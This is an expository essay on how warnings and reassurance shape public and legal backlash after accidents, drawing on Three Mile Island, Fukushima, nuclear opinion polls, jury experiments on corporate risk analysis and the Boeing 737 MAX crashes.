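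Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators throttled the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The top of the core then boiled dry and overheated. Engineers discovered that about half of the core had melted only in the 1980s, when they could get cameras inside. Very little radioactivity escaped, and Kasperson and colleagues judged that nobody was likely to die from it.

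The public received conflicting statements about the accident. On the first morning, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor told reporters everything was under control. That afternoon, he said the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe. Two days later, NRC officials in Washington misinterpreted a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation, which the governor at first declined to order. He then advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Well over 100,000 people left the area.

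That weekend, news spread that a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor might explode. NRC experts disagreed about whether it could, but eventually concluded that there was too little oxygen for an explosion.

According to the President's Commission, neither Metropolitan Edison nor the NRC had a specific plan for informing the public in an accident. The company lost its credibility with officials and journalists in three days, partly because it was slow to confirm bad news. Babcock & Wilcox deliberately said nothing, even when its managers believed others were spreading misinformation. Order returned only when a single NRC official, Harold Denton, began making all the statements from the site about the plant's condition.

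The commission analysed whom reporters had quoted and found more reassuring statements about the accident than alarming ones, although many people thought the news media had exaggerated the danger. People were still frightened, and the reassurance may have had little value by then because it came from the same kinds of experts who had said that such an accident would not happen.

The commission traced the accident partly to complacency. After years of operation without harm to the public, the belief that the plants were safe enough had become a conviction, and people had therefore neglected precautions that could have prevented the accident. The commission wanted the industry and its regulators to assume that nuclear power is by its nature potentially dangerous, though it did not recommend a halt to new plants. The reassurance seems to have made the accident more shocking, and it may also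 have made the accident more likely, because the people giving the reassurance believed it.

### Polls and ballot measures after the accident

CBS News, at first together with *The New York Times*, has asked Americans for decades whether they approve of building more nuclear power plants.

| Poll | What had just happened | Approved of building more plants |
|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | | 69% |
| April 1979 | Three Mile Island | 46% |
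| 1986 | Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | | 57% |
| March 2011 | Fukushima | 43% |

The fall of 23 percentage points between 1977 and 1979 is very large for an accident that killed nobody. The accident may not have caused all of it, because the two polls were 21 months apart and critics were campaigning throughout. Opinion fell further after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, so hearing about the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had not prepared Americans for a reactor fire that spread fallout across Europe.

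Utilities in the United States had already lost their enthusiasm for building reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The accident made things worse. Kasperson and colleagues say it led to stricter regulation, greater public opposition and the financial ruin of the plant's owner. They add that operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although starting up and shutting down are the riskiest stages of operation. Some of the backlash may therefore have made reactors slightly less safe.

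People who opposed new plants did not necessarily want to close the old ones. In 1980, 1982 and 1987, Maine voters rejected proposals to shut the Maine Yankee plant. In 1980, Oregon voters blocked new plants until the federal government had a permanent site for nuclear waste, but they later refused three times to close the existing Trojan plant. In 1988, about two-thirds of Massachusetts voters opposed closing the state's two plants.

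The exception was Rancho Seco, near Sacramento in California, which local voters closed in June 1989, a year after narrowly letting it continue. Its reactor was a Babcock & Wilcox design like the one at Three Mile Island, but the plant had also had a serious malfunction in 1985, repeated shutdowns and high costs. The plant's own poor record probably mattered more than the Three Mile Island accident a decade earlier.

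The contrast between polls and ballots has at least two explanations. Closing a working plant raises electricity bills and eliminates jobs, while opposing a hypothetical one does neither. People who live with a plant for years also learn something about how it is run, so they learn less about it from a distant accident. People closest to the Three Mile Island accident reacted differently. In 1982, voters in three surrounding counties opposed restarting the plant's undamaged first reactor by about two to one, but the NRC let it restart in 1985.

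Three Mile Island fits the prediction that accidents cause more alarm after reassurance, but Metropolitan Edison's behaviour during the first three days could also explain the alarm. A company that had warned the public for years and then misled them about a leak might have lost its credibility just as fast.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan is a particularly clear case of reassurance before an accident, because power companies and officials had told communities near the plants for decades that a severe accident could not happen there. The Japanese now commonly call this belief the "safety myth".

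In 1997 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned that a large earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster and that each would make the other harder to deal with. In 2008 staff at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami more than 15 metres high, far higher than the plant could withstand, could reach the site. TEPCO's managers asked for more research instead of building defences.

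In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, with Ishibashi among its members, called the accident man-made and concluded that TEPCO, the regulators and the government could have foreseen and prevented it. TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The commission also found that TEPCO had resisted tougher safety rules partly because they could weaken its position in lawsuits. The worked example leaves out this drawback of reassurance. Once a company has told a court and local residents that its plant is safe, building a higher sea wall can look like an admission that it wasn't.

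The reaction in Japan was strong. In June 2011, 74% of respondents to a poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* supported gradually phasing out nuclear power. By May 2012 every reactor had stopped, although two restarted that summer. But Japan did not ban nuclear power. The government that took office in December 2012 dropped its predecessor's phase-out plan, and 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2024. In February 2023, for the first time since the accident, more respondents to an *Asahi Shimbun* poll favoured restarting reactors than opposed it.

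Polls like these usually question different people each time. Risk perception researchers Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist had a better comparison because they surveyed the same 790 Swiss residents about nuclear power five months before the accident and again directly afterwards. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust in those responsible for it had fallen, and people saw more risks and fewer benefits.

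People's earlier views still mattered a great deal. Those who had trusted the operators and authorities more before the accident also tended to trust them more after it, and at both times trust was closely related to how much risk and benefit people saw in nuclear power. The accident made views less favorable on average without greatly changing who was for nuclear power and who was against it. We would expect this if people start with different estimates of how careless the industry is, because their estimates would still differ after the same accident.

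The study is a limited test of warnings because Visschers and Siegrist did not compare people who had heard warnings with people who had heard reassurance. The Swiss were also judging their own plants based on an accident in Japan, 9,000 kilometres away, and an accident in Switzerland might have destroyed the trust that survived this one.

The most drastic response came from Germany, which had no accident. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors. Within days of the tsunami it ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and in June 2011 parliament voted to close all of them by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Merkel said her view of the risk had changed because the accident had happened in a country as technologically advanced as Japan.

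This is a clear statement of signal value. Many Western Europeans had been able to dismiss Chernobyl as the product of a bad Soviet design and a secretive government, but they could not dismiss Fukushima that way. The French and British governments had the same information, however, and went on supporting nuclear power, so something besides the accident must explain Germany's decision. France depended on nuclear power for about three-quarters of its electricity, so an exit would have been far more expensive there. In the United States, Gallup found that 57% of people favoured nuclear energy both just before the accident and a year later.

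### How critics' warnings feed campaigns for bans

Germany had an unusually strong anti-nuclear movement. In the 1970s protesters stopped a reactor from being built at Wyhl, in the south-west, by occupying the site. The Green Party, founded in 1980, grew partly out of these protests. In 2002, when the Greens governed with the Social Democrats, parliament passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Merkel's decision in 2011 mostly restored this policy, which she had weakened months earlier. Two weeks after the tsunami, the Greens came second in a state election in Baden-Württemberg and went on to lead a state government for the first time.

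Critics' earlier warnings seem to have given the campaign for a ban several advantages that would otherwise have taken years to build. Opponents already had experts whom journalists knew, an explanation of why reactors fail, a party with seats in parliament and a law that had once been in force. Frightened voters in a country without these might have wanted a ban just as much, but they could not have got one as quickly.

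This fits the account by Kasperson and colleagues, who include activist groups among those who amplify information about risk. They argue that when a risk becomes part of a political conflict, each side recruits new supporters and its members interpret later events in line with its position. They also expect public disputes between experts to make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. A critic's warning might therefore raise the signal value of an accident even if most people did not believe it when they heard it. Hindsight bias would add to this effect by making the critic seem more perceptive than they did at the time.

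The worked example shows why a critic's warning may have the opposite effect to a developer's. The developer's warning changes how often people expect a careful operator to have an accident, while a critic's is more likely to persuade them that the operator isn't careful. Suppose critics raise the public's initial estimate of the chance that the operator is careless from 10% to 30%. After the accident, that estimate rises to 94% if the operator had claimed one accident in 1,000 years, and 64% if it had claimed one in 100. A candid developer still does better than a reassuring one, but much worse than it would have without the critics.

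The critics' influence is easy to overstate. Before Three Mile Island, they had won few ballot measures in the United States despite their warnings. In June 1976 Californians rejected strict limits on nuclear plants by about two to one, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures that November. The critics did not win consistently after the accident either, as the votes in Maine, Oregon and Massachusetts show. Movements also tend to grow where people already distrust a technology, so Germany's movement may have been a result of public opposition as well as a cause of it.

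Some places restricted nuclear power without an accident to prompt them. Just before the 1976 vote, California's legislature banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, partly to draw support away from the stricter initiative. In November 1978, Austrians voted by a margin of less than one percentage point not to open a nuclear plant they had already built. Critics' warnings were enough in California once they identified a specific weakness that the industry could not deny, and in Austria once the government had staked its reputation on the outcome.

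An accident can speed up a dispute that is already under way, as Three Mile Island did in Sweden. Disagreement over nuclear power had helped bring down a Swedish government in 1978. After the accident, the main parties agreed to a referendum, which took place in March 1980. All three options on the ballot involved an eventual phase-out, and parliament then set 2010 as the deadline. In 2010, however, parliament voted to let new reactors replace old ones.

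### How long the backlash lasted

American support for nuclear power is at or near its highest recorded level. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that in March 2025, 61% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy for electricity, one point below the 2010 record, and 35% opposed it. The polling firm Bisconti Research (2026) reports that support rose from about half of the public in 1983 to about three-quarters in 2026, the highest in its series.

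Measured support for nuclear power depends heavily on who is asking and how. *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025), from the American Nuclear Society's news service, ANS Nuclear Cafe, compares four polls that all found high support but sometimes differed widely in the details. Bisconti's figures were the highest. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which 81% of respondents said it was important to use nuclear energy together with wind and solar to provide affordable electricity. The question links nuclear power to two more popular sources and to lower bills, so the result probably overstates enthusiasm for reactors.

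Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power in March 2026. That was the highest share since Gallup first asked the question in 2013, but more people wanted greater emphasis on solar (66%) and wind (55%).

People remain much warier of a reactor near their homes. Gallup found that 45% would favour a nuclear plant in their area and 53% would oppose one, down from 63% in 2001 and 59% in 2007. A majority is still opposed 47 years after Three Mile Island. Accidents can't be the whole reason, since many people also object to warehouses and wind turbines nearby.

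Older people, who are more likely to remember the accidents, were not consistently more opposed to nuclear power. Among those aged 55 and over, 59% opposed a plant in their area, compared with 47% of those under 35. But in the detailed results from Gallup (2026), 44% of the older group wanted more national emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 40% of the younger group. The gap between men and women was far larger than either age gap, with 61% of men and 31% of women wanting more emphasis on nuclear power.

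The recovery has depended on more than the time since the last accident. Support in Gallup's older series fell to its low of 44% in 2016, five years after Fukushima, when oil and gas were cheap. Data centres' demand for electricity and concern about climate change have since given people new reasons to want reactors. According to ecoAmerica, worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, but cost remains a primary concern. Accidents seem to matter less to people when they feel they need the electricity. This agrees with Visschers and Siegrist's finding that perceived benefits continued to shape acceptance after Fukushima.

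Decades without another serious accident in the United States must also have helped. The worked example gives a rough idea of how slowly such evidence accumulates. After its accident, the operator that had claimed one accident in 1,000 years would need about 75 years without another before the public again put the chance that it was careless at only 10%. The operator that had claimed one in 100 years would need about 35. A warning could therefore shorten the backlash as well as soften it, though real opinion also depends on fuel prices and how much people have forgotten.

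The recovery may also be fragile. Bisconti Research found that most Americans only somewhat favour or somewhat oppose nuclear energy, and people without strong opinions could change their minds quickly after another accident.

Laws and closures have outlasted the opinions that produced them. California's 1976 ban on new reactors survived a challenge in the US Supreme Court in 1983 and was still in force more than 40 years later. The first reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money, but it remained intact enough to reopen, and in 2024 its owner announced plans to do so to supply Microsoft. Most of Germany's reactors can't be reopened because their owners have spent years taking them apart.

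## How a warning becomes proof that the developer knew: corporate risk analysis and the Boeing 737 MAX

TEPCO's 2008 tsunami calculation did nothing to protect the Fukushima Daiichi plant, but it became important evidence against the company's managers. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen in damages. In 2025 a higher court overturned the order because, unlike the first court, it thought the executives had too little reason to expect such a wave.

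A company that warns the public about a danger provides evidence that it knew, so nobody has to search its files to find out. If people blame a company more for harm it foresaw, an honest warning could sharpen the backlash.

### From harm to blame

People seem to come to blame a company for an accident in several steps. They first ask whether the company could have expected the harm. Then they come across a memo, an email or a public warning showing that somebody there did expect it. This leads them to imagine what the company could have done differently, and the more easily they can imagine the company preventing the harm, the more they hold it responsible.

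The carmaker that said nothing about glare may leave no such record, but people do not take the lack of one as proof of innocence. Nobes and Martin (2022), in *They should have known better*, ran two experiments with about 340 people each, varying how negligent a driver was and how bad the outcome was. Most participants recommended heavy punishment only if the driver was negligent and the outcome was bad. The researchers also concluded that people often assume negligence when a description of an accident doesn't mention it. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe a similar "backwards inference", in which people infer from a bad outcome what the person responsible was thinking.

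Avoiding knowledge of a risk is a weak excuse too. The experiments in *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* found that people consider how much effort it would have taken to learn about a risk. If learning would have taken little effort and helped others a lot, they infer that someone who didn't bother cares little about other people. A carmaker that never tested its sensors in bright light could therefore expect little sympathy for not knowing about glare.

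### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias makes the silent company's position worse. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the bias in 1975 with an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who knew how the war ended judged that outcome to have been more likely than people who didn't know. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* explains that the bias could affect blame because, if an accident seems to have been likely, the person who caused it no longer seems unlucky.

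Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi tested for hindsight bias in people eligible for jury service. They asked one group whether it was reckless to keep running trains over a stretch of track that safety officials had found dangerous. Another group answered the same question after learning that an accident had happened there. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that jurors have substantial hindsight bias and that judges should set punitive damages instead.

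Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes this, partly because the participants never deliberated as a jury would. He also points out that an accident is evidence. People probably estimated the danger of launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather much more accurately after it exploded than before. The worked example about the nuclear operator used the same reasoning, and it would be odd to call that a bias. It is a mistake, though, to assume that the company should have known beforehand what everyone learned from the accident.

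A specific warning might limit this mistake by recording how likely the accident looked beforehand. If the carmaker had published an estimate of one glare-related crash per billion miles, people would find it harder to insist that the crash was bound to happen. But they might also conclude that the company knew somebody would die.

### Why people blame those who knew

In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate the events in a series that ended badly. In the first experiment, people rated deliberate actions higher for both cause and blame than accidental actions or purely physical events, and they rated later events higher than earlier ones. The second experiment also varied foreseeability, and people rated highly foreseeable actions as more blameworthy and more causal.

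People unsurprisingly attach more blame to foreseeable harm. Foreseeability also affects their judgments of causation, which is stranger, because a lawnmower breaks down in the same way whether or not its owner expects it to. Gilbert, Tenney and colleagues investigated this effect in three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* (2015). Gilbert, a psychologist and former litigator, has also described the experiments for general readers.

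In the first experiment, Julia's lawnmower malfunctions and destroys her own prize-winning tulips. Half of the participants also read that her mechanic had told her the mower was prone to malfunctions. These participants were more likely to name Julia as the main cause of the damage and rated her causal role higher, although she did the same thing in both versions. She obviously didn't want to destroy her own flowers, so participants can't have been reacting to malice.

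In the second experiment, Josh lends his car to his friend Sarah, who has a serious accident. Participants rated Josh as more of a cause of the accident when he knew about the brake problems than when he didn't. But if he had also warned Sarah about them, his rating was almost as low as when he knew nothing.

In the third experiment, which used Julia's story again, participants listed four ways the tulips could have survived, such as fixing the mower or asking her boyfriend to mow. The alternatives they listed were equally effective whether or not Julia knew about the fault, but were more under her control when she did know. The more control participants thought she had, the more they rated her as the cause.

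These results suggest that knowledge increases blame mainly by making it easier to think of things the person should have done. A warning rules out one of them, since nobody can say "if only Josh had told her". That is good news for companies that warn, but Josh's case was unusually easy because he could tell the one person able to avoid the danger exactly what was wrong. People could still have said that he should have repaired the brakes or kept the car at home, but apparently this mattered little to them. The experiment also measured only how much people thought Josh had caused the accident, which is just one part of blame, and Gilbert's account doesn't mention any risk to others, such as pedestrians.

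People may imagine more ways that the company that warned about glare could have acted differently. It could have fitted a second sensor, switched the system off in bright sunlight or delayed the launch, and a large company seems to have much more control over such things than Julia had over her lawnmower.

### The Ford Pinto and the 1999 verdict against General Motors

American jurors have reacted strongly to evidence that a carmaker considered and rejected a safety improvement. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) reviews the best-known cases.

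In 1972 a Ford Pinto stopped on a freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the courts later reduced to $3.5 million. Ford became notorious for a study comparing the cost of preventing fuel-tank fires with the value of the lives that would be saved. Ford estimated the cost at $137.5 million, or $11 per vehicle, and the benefits at $49.6 million, using a value of $200,000 for each death.

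Ford had prepared the study in response to a possible federal rule, and it dealt with fires after rollovers. The Pinto's problem, which killed the driver, was fires after rear-end collisions. Lawyers still used the study to portray the company as indifferent to human life. A document that proves foreknowledge can therefore damage a company even if it concerns a different danger, which should worry a company whose warnings cover many possible harms.

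General Motors (GM) had a similar document. In 1973 its engineer Edward Ivey calculated that preventing all deaths from fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He also valued each death at $200,000, though he added that a human life was really beyond value. In a Georgia case about a man who burned to death in a GM pickup truck, jurors who had heard about the analysis repeatedly told an interviewer that GM "knew".

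The memo also featured in a Los Angeles trial in 1999. A speeding drunk driver had hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, severely burning six people, four of them children. The plaintiffs argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost GM $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion. One juror objected that people like him were "just like numbers" to the company.

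Viscusi thinks GM's numbers were badly wrong. Companies had valued a life at what courts typically paid bereaved families, which mostly reflects lost income. Economists instead use the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If workers accept $910 a year for an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death, 10,000 workers together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. At $7 million per life, a typical estimate around the time of the trial, moving the tank would have been worth about $77 per car, nearly nine times its cost. Some of the jurors' anger was therefore justified even by an economist's standards.

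### Viscusi's experiments on corporate risk analysis

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi tested whether a company would fare better if it analyzed risks properly. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case in which a car's electrical system had caused deaths. In the main versions, a safer design would have cost $400 per vehicle, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten expected deaths. The courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages and how much. A follow-up with 206 people tested two more versions.

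| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the US road safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: an engineer did an analysis, but the company ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: the company explained how such analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

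At $3 million per life, preventing ten deaths was worth $30 million, so a $40 million change failed the regulator's test. But participants awarded ten times as much in damages against the company that had applied this test as against the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suggests they treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to make the company take safety more seriously.

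The company without an analysis had still thought there might be some risk, though not a significant one. The experiment therefore compares a vague suspicion with a detailed calculation, which is close to the difference between a general and a specific warning. Specific knowledge made punishment much heavier, but not more likely.

The cost of safety also had little effect on participants' decisions. In another version, the company could have saved lives for $1 million each instead of $4 million, which made its refusal much harder to defend. But the share favouring punitive damages rose only from 85% to 92%, and the median award stayed the same.

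In the last row of the table, the company explained that its earlier analyses had led to stronger doors and stability controls, and that in this case it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. This explanation brought the median award back down to the level for a company that had done no analysis. A company that publishes its risk estimates may therefore benefit from also saying how it acted on them.

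Viscusi fears that verdicts like those against Ford and GM have taught companies not to look for dangers. After GM recalled millions of cars in 2014 because of faulty ignition switches, a 315-page investigation it commissioned mentioned no studies of the switch's safety. The company had told staff to avoid the word "defect". Managers used the term "GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting to do something that nobody intended to do. Viscusi infers, without direct evidence, that past lawsuits probably encouraged this culture, which did not protect GM from a scandal.

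### Disputes over the jury research

Viscusi attributes the jurors' behaviour partly to hindsight bias. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the experimental results but doubts this explanation. All the participants knew about the accident, so hindsight can't explain why they punished some versions of the company more than others. Viscusi also had no evidence that people who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests that risk analysts' values may instead clash with those of ordinary people, who may object to the trade-off itself.

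Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, makes a similar point about another of Viscusi's experiments, in which an airline had declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door. In one version there was a 1 in 10 chance of $15,000 in damage, and in another there was a one-in-a-million chance of a $1.5 billion disaster that would kill 290 people. The expected loss was $1,500 in every version, less than the cost of the repair, but 84% of participants overall awarded punitive damages.

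Viscusi treats these participants as mistaken, but Feigenson replies that they may think a company should take any reasonable precaution against a foreseeable accident unless the cost is far out of proportion to the risk. Nearly a third of a group of judges also awarded punitive damages, and 69% did so when 290 people had died. So many judges would be unlikely to make an obvious error.

The experiment also suggests that severity strongly affects punishment. Between 74% and 78% of participants awarded punitive damages when the airline had damaged only property, compared with 95% or 96% when people had died. Severity had little effect on how Laughery's students divided responsibility for product accidents, but they were not deciding how much to punish anyone.

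Real juries are much less eager to punish than these participants. Feigenson cites a study of 74 US counties between 1988 and 1990, where juries awarded punitive damages in only 8.6% of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won. Most of those trials presumably lacked a document as damaging as the Ivey memo, and real jurors also hear a defence. Viscusi's percentages are therefore more useful for comparing the versions of a story than for predicting what a court will do.

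Exxon (later ExxonMobil) partly funded the research in *Punitive Damages*, a 2002 book that includes Viscusi's experiment. The company had an interest in the results because a jury had ordered it to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Lempert warns that a sponsor can distort the evidence by choosing which questions to fund, even if the researchers do excellent work. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2008, the court said in a footnote, reproduced in the blog post *Exxon-tainted research?*, that it declined to rely on this research because of its funding. *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping* (2010) argues that courts should instead judge such studies by their reliability, validity and transparency.

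By that standard, the finding about risk analysis is plausible but not well established. It comes from one main experiment and a small follow-up by the same researcher, in which individuals read short summaries. Other psychologists, using cases about lawnmowers and borrowed cars, also found support for the idea that knowledge increases perceived responsibility.

### Secret knowledge and open warnings

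None of these companies had warned its customers. GM's calculation was in an internal memo. Ford had sent its study to the federal road safety regulator, but most car buyers could have heard of it only after the magazine *Mother Jones* published it in 1977. The company in Viscusi's experiment did its analysis for its own design decisions, and the story mentions no public warning. By contrast, a company that warns openly has not deceived anybody, and it has given customers, regulators and critics a chance to object. If a regulator reads the warning and still approves the product, the regulator is also accountable for the accident.

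How much an open warning helps depends on why people are angry. It should remove much of the anger if they mind that the company hid the danger, but if they mind that it put a price on people's lives, announcing the price in advance won't make it more acceptable. MacCoun's explanation suggests that people object to the pricing itself, in which case companies that publish careful estimates of how many people their products might kill would still face that anger.

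A public warning also makes it certain that people will learn the company knew of the risk. Anyone can quote the warning an hour after the accident, whereas a secret memo may never be found. A company that stays silent therefore faces mild blame if its memo stays hidden and severe blame if it comes out.

Josh's conversation with Sarah seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing this difference, and the result favours openness. The product experiments also favour openness. Students assigned a trampoline maker less responsibility when the trampoline carried a warning, even though the warning proved that the maker had foreseen broken necks. In these studies, though, the warning reached someone who could have avoided the harm.

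A proper test would compare reactions to the same accident when the company did not know about the danger, knew and kept quiet, knew and announced it, or announced it and fixed it. The victim would be a bystander, and participants would separately rate blame, punishment and support for a ban. No published study appears to have done this.

### What pilots and regulators knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a version of an airliner that first flew in 1967. Its engines are larger and sit further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tends to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

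Boeing designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. After that change, a false reading from one sensor could activate it repeatedly.

Boeing had commercial reasons to say little about MCAS. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification and training work. In March 2016 the company asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

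The FAA officials responsible for training believed that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, noticed in a simulator that it now also operated at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but the officials did not learn of the change until after the first crash.

Boeing also had evidence that a malfunction could be dangerous. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the system in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether a single failed sensor could set off the system. In 2017 Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes, but it did not tell the airlines or the FAA.

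### The first crash and the bulletin

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS during a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew cut power to the motor that tilts the tail, and they landed safely. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same plane. They tried to counter MCAS for several minutes before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

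On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a faulty sensor could make the tail push the nose down repeatedly. It told pilots to respond with an existing procedure, which included cutting power to the tail's motor. The FAA made the instructions mandatory the next day. Neither document named MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines only on 10 November. The union representing American Airlines pilots told its members that this was the first description they had seen.

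Union officials met Boeing executives later that month and complained that the Lion Air pilots had not even known the system was on the plane. A Boeing vice-president replied that the company tried not to overload crews with unnecessary information. On 27 November Boeing told the public that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

The FAA's analysts were less confident. In early December they estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the roughly 45-year life of the fleet, or one every three years. They assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the failure correctly. The agency decided the instructions to pilots made the risk acceptable while Boeing rewrote the software. The public did not learn about the estimate until a congressional committee released it a year later.

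| | Before the first crash | Between the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Knew that MCAS relied on one sensor and that a slow response could be catastrophic | Was rewriting the software |
| FAA | Knew about MCAS, but its training officials did not know about the low-speed change | Estimated about 15 more fatal crashes without a fix |
| Pilots | Had no explanation of MCAS in their manuals | Had a procedure, then a description of the system |
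| Passengers | Knew nothing about MCAS | Heard from Boeing that the plane was safe |

### The second crash and the grounding

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had again given false readings. The pilots cut power to the tail's motor, as the bulletin instructed, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

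China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the plane, then grounded it on 13 March. The MAX did not return to service in the United States until late 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and the FAA required simulator training for pilots.

### How the late disclosure affected the backlash

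The bulletin was both an admission about the first crash and a warning about a second. It seemed to work for a few months. No major regulator grounded the plane, airlines kept flying it, and Boeing's share price reached a record high on 1 March 2019. Lion Air's co-founder was furious with Boeing for drawing attention to the airline's maintenance and the pilots' actions, but most travellers probably never heard about the dispute.

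After the second crash, the bulletin became evidence against Boeing because it proved that the company had known for four months that one bad sensor could make the plane dive. People could also see that Boeing and the FAA should have grounded the planes until the new software was ready. In Gilbert and colleagues' terms, the bulletin meant that people could no longer think "if only they had told the pilots," but they could still imagine a more obvious way to have prevented the crash.

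Boeing had given the pilots a procedure to follow, so it could have hoped to shift responsibility to them, as manufacturers do with warning labels. Some American politicians argued that better-trained pilots would have saved both planes. But the Ethiopian pilots had followed part of the procedure and still lost control. They also had not chosen the risk the way a trampoline owner does, and passengers had even less choice because nobody had warned them.

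It is hard to say how much the disclosure itself contributed to the backlash. Two similar crashes of a nearly new plane within five months would have alarmed people even if Boeing had said nothing, and the resemblance between the two flight paths was one of the FAA's reasons for grounding the fleet. The reassurance Boeing gave passengers in November may also have done more damage than the warning it gave pilots. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that this reassurance and later statements had misled investors. It neither admitted nor denied them.

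We can learn even less from the case about how an early and complete warning would have affected Boeing's reputation, because such a warning might have prevented the crashes. If pilots had practised the failure in a simulator, more of them would have recognised it. Regulators who understood how far MCAS could move the tail might have insisted on a second sensor. Boeing would have had to pay for training and a redesign, and few people outside the industry would have heard of MCAS.

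### The congressional findings and the criminal case

After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had made faulty technical assumptions and concealed important information, and that the FAA had failed in its oversight. In December 2020 Congress responded to the crashes with a law that, among other things, required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilot.

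The criminal case was also about disclosure. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal fine. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the agreement. They also charged Forkner with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

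A company that had openly described the low-speed change could not have faced this charge. An unsafe design can lead to lawsuits and lost sales, but prosecutors usually need more than that to bring a fraud case, and here they had Boeing's silence towards the FAA. In October 2022 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, went further and ruled that the conspiracy had directly harmed the people who died in the crashes, according to *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the U.S. Department of Justice's timeline of the case. He treated withholding a warning as a cause of death, much as Gilbert's participants treated Josh's silence as a cause of Sarah's accident.

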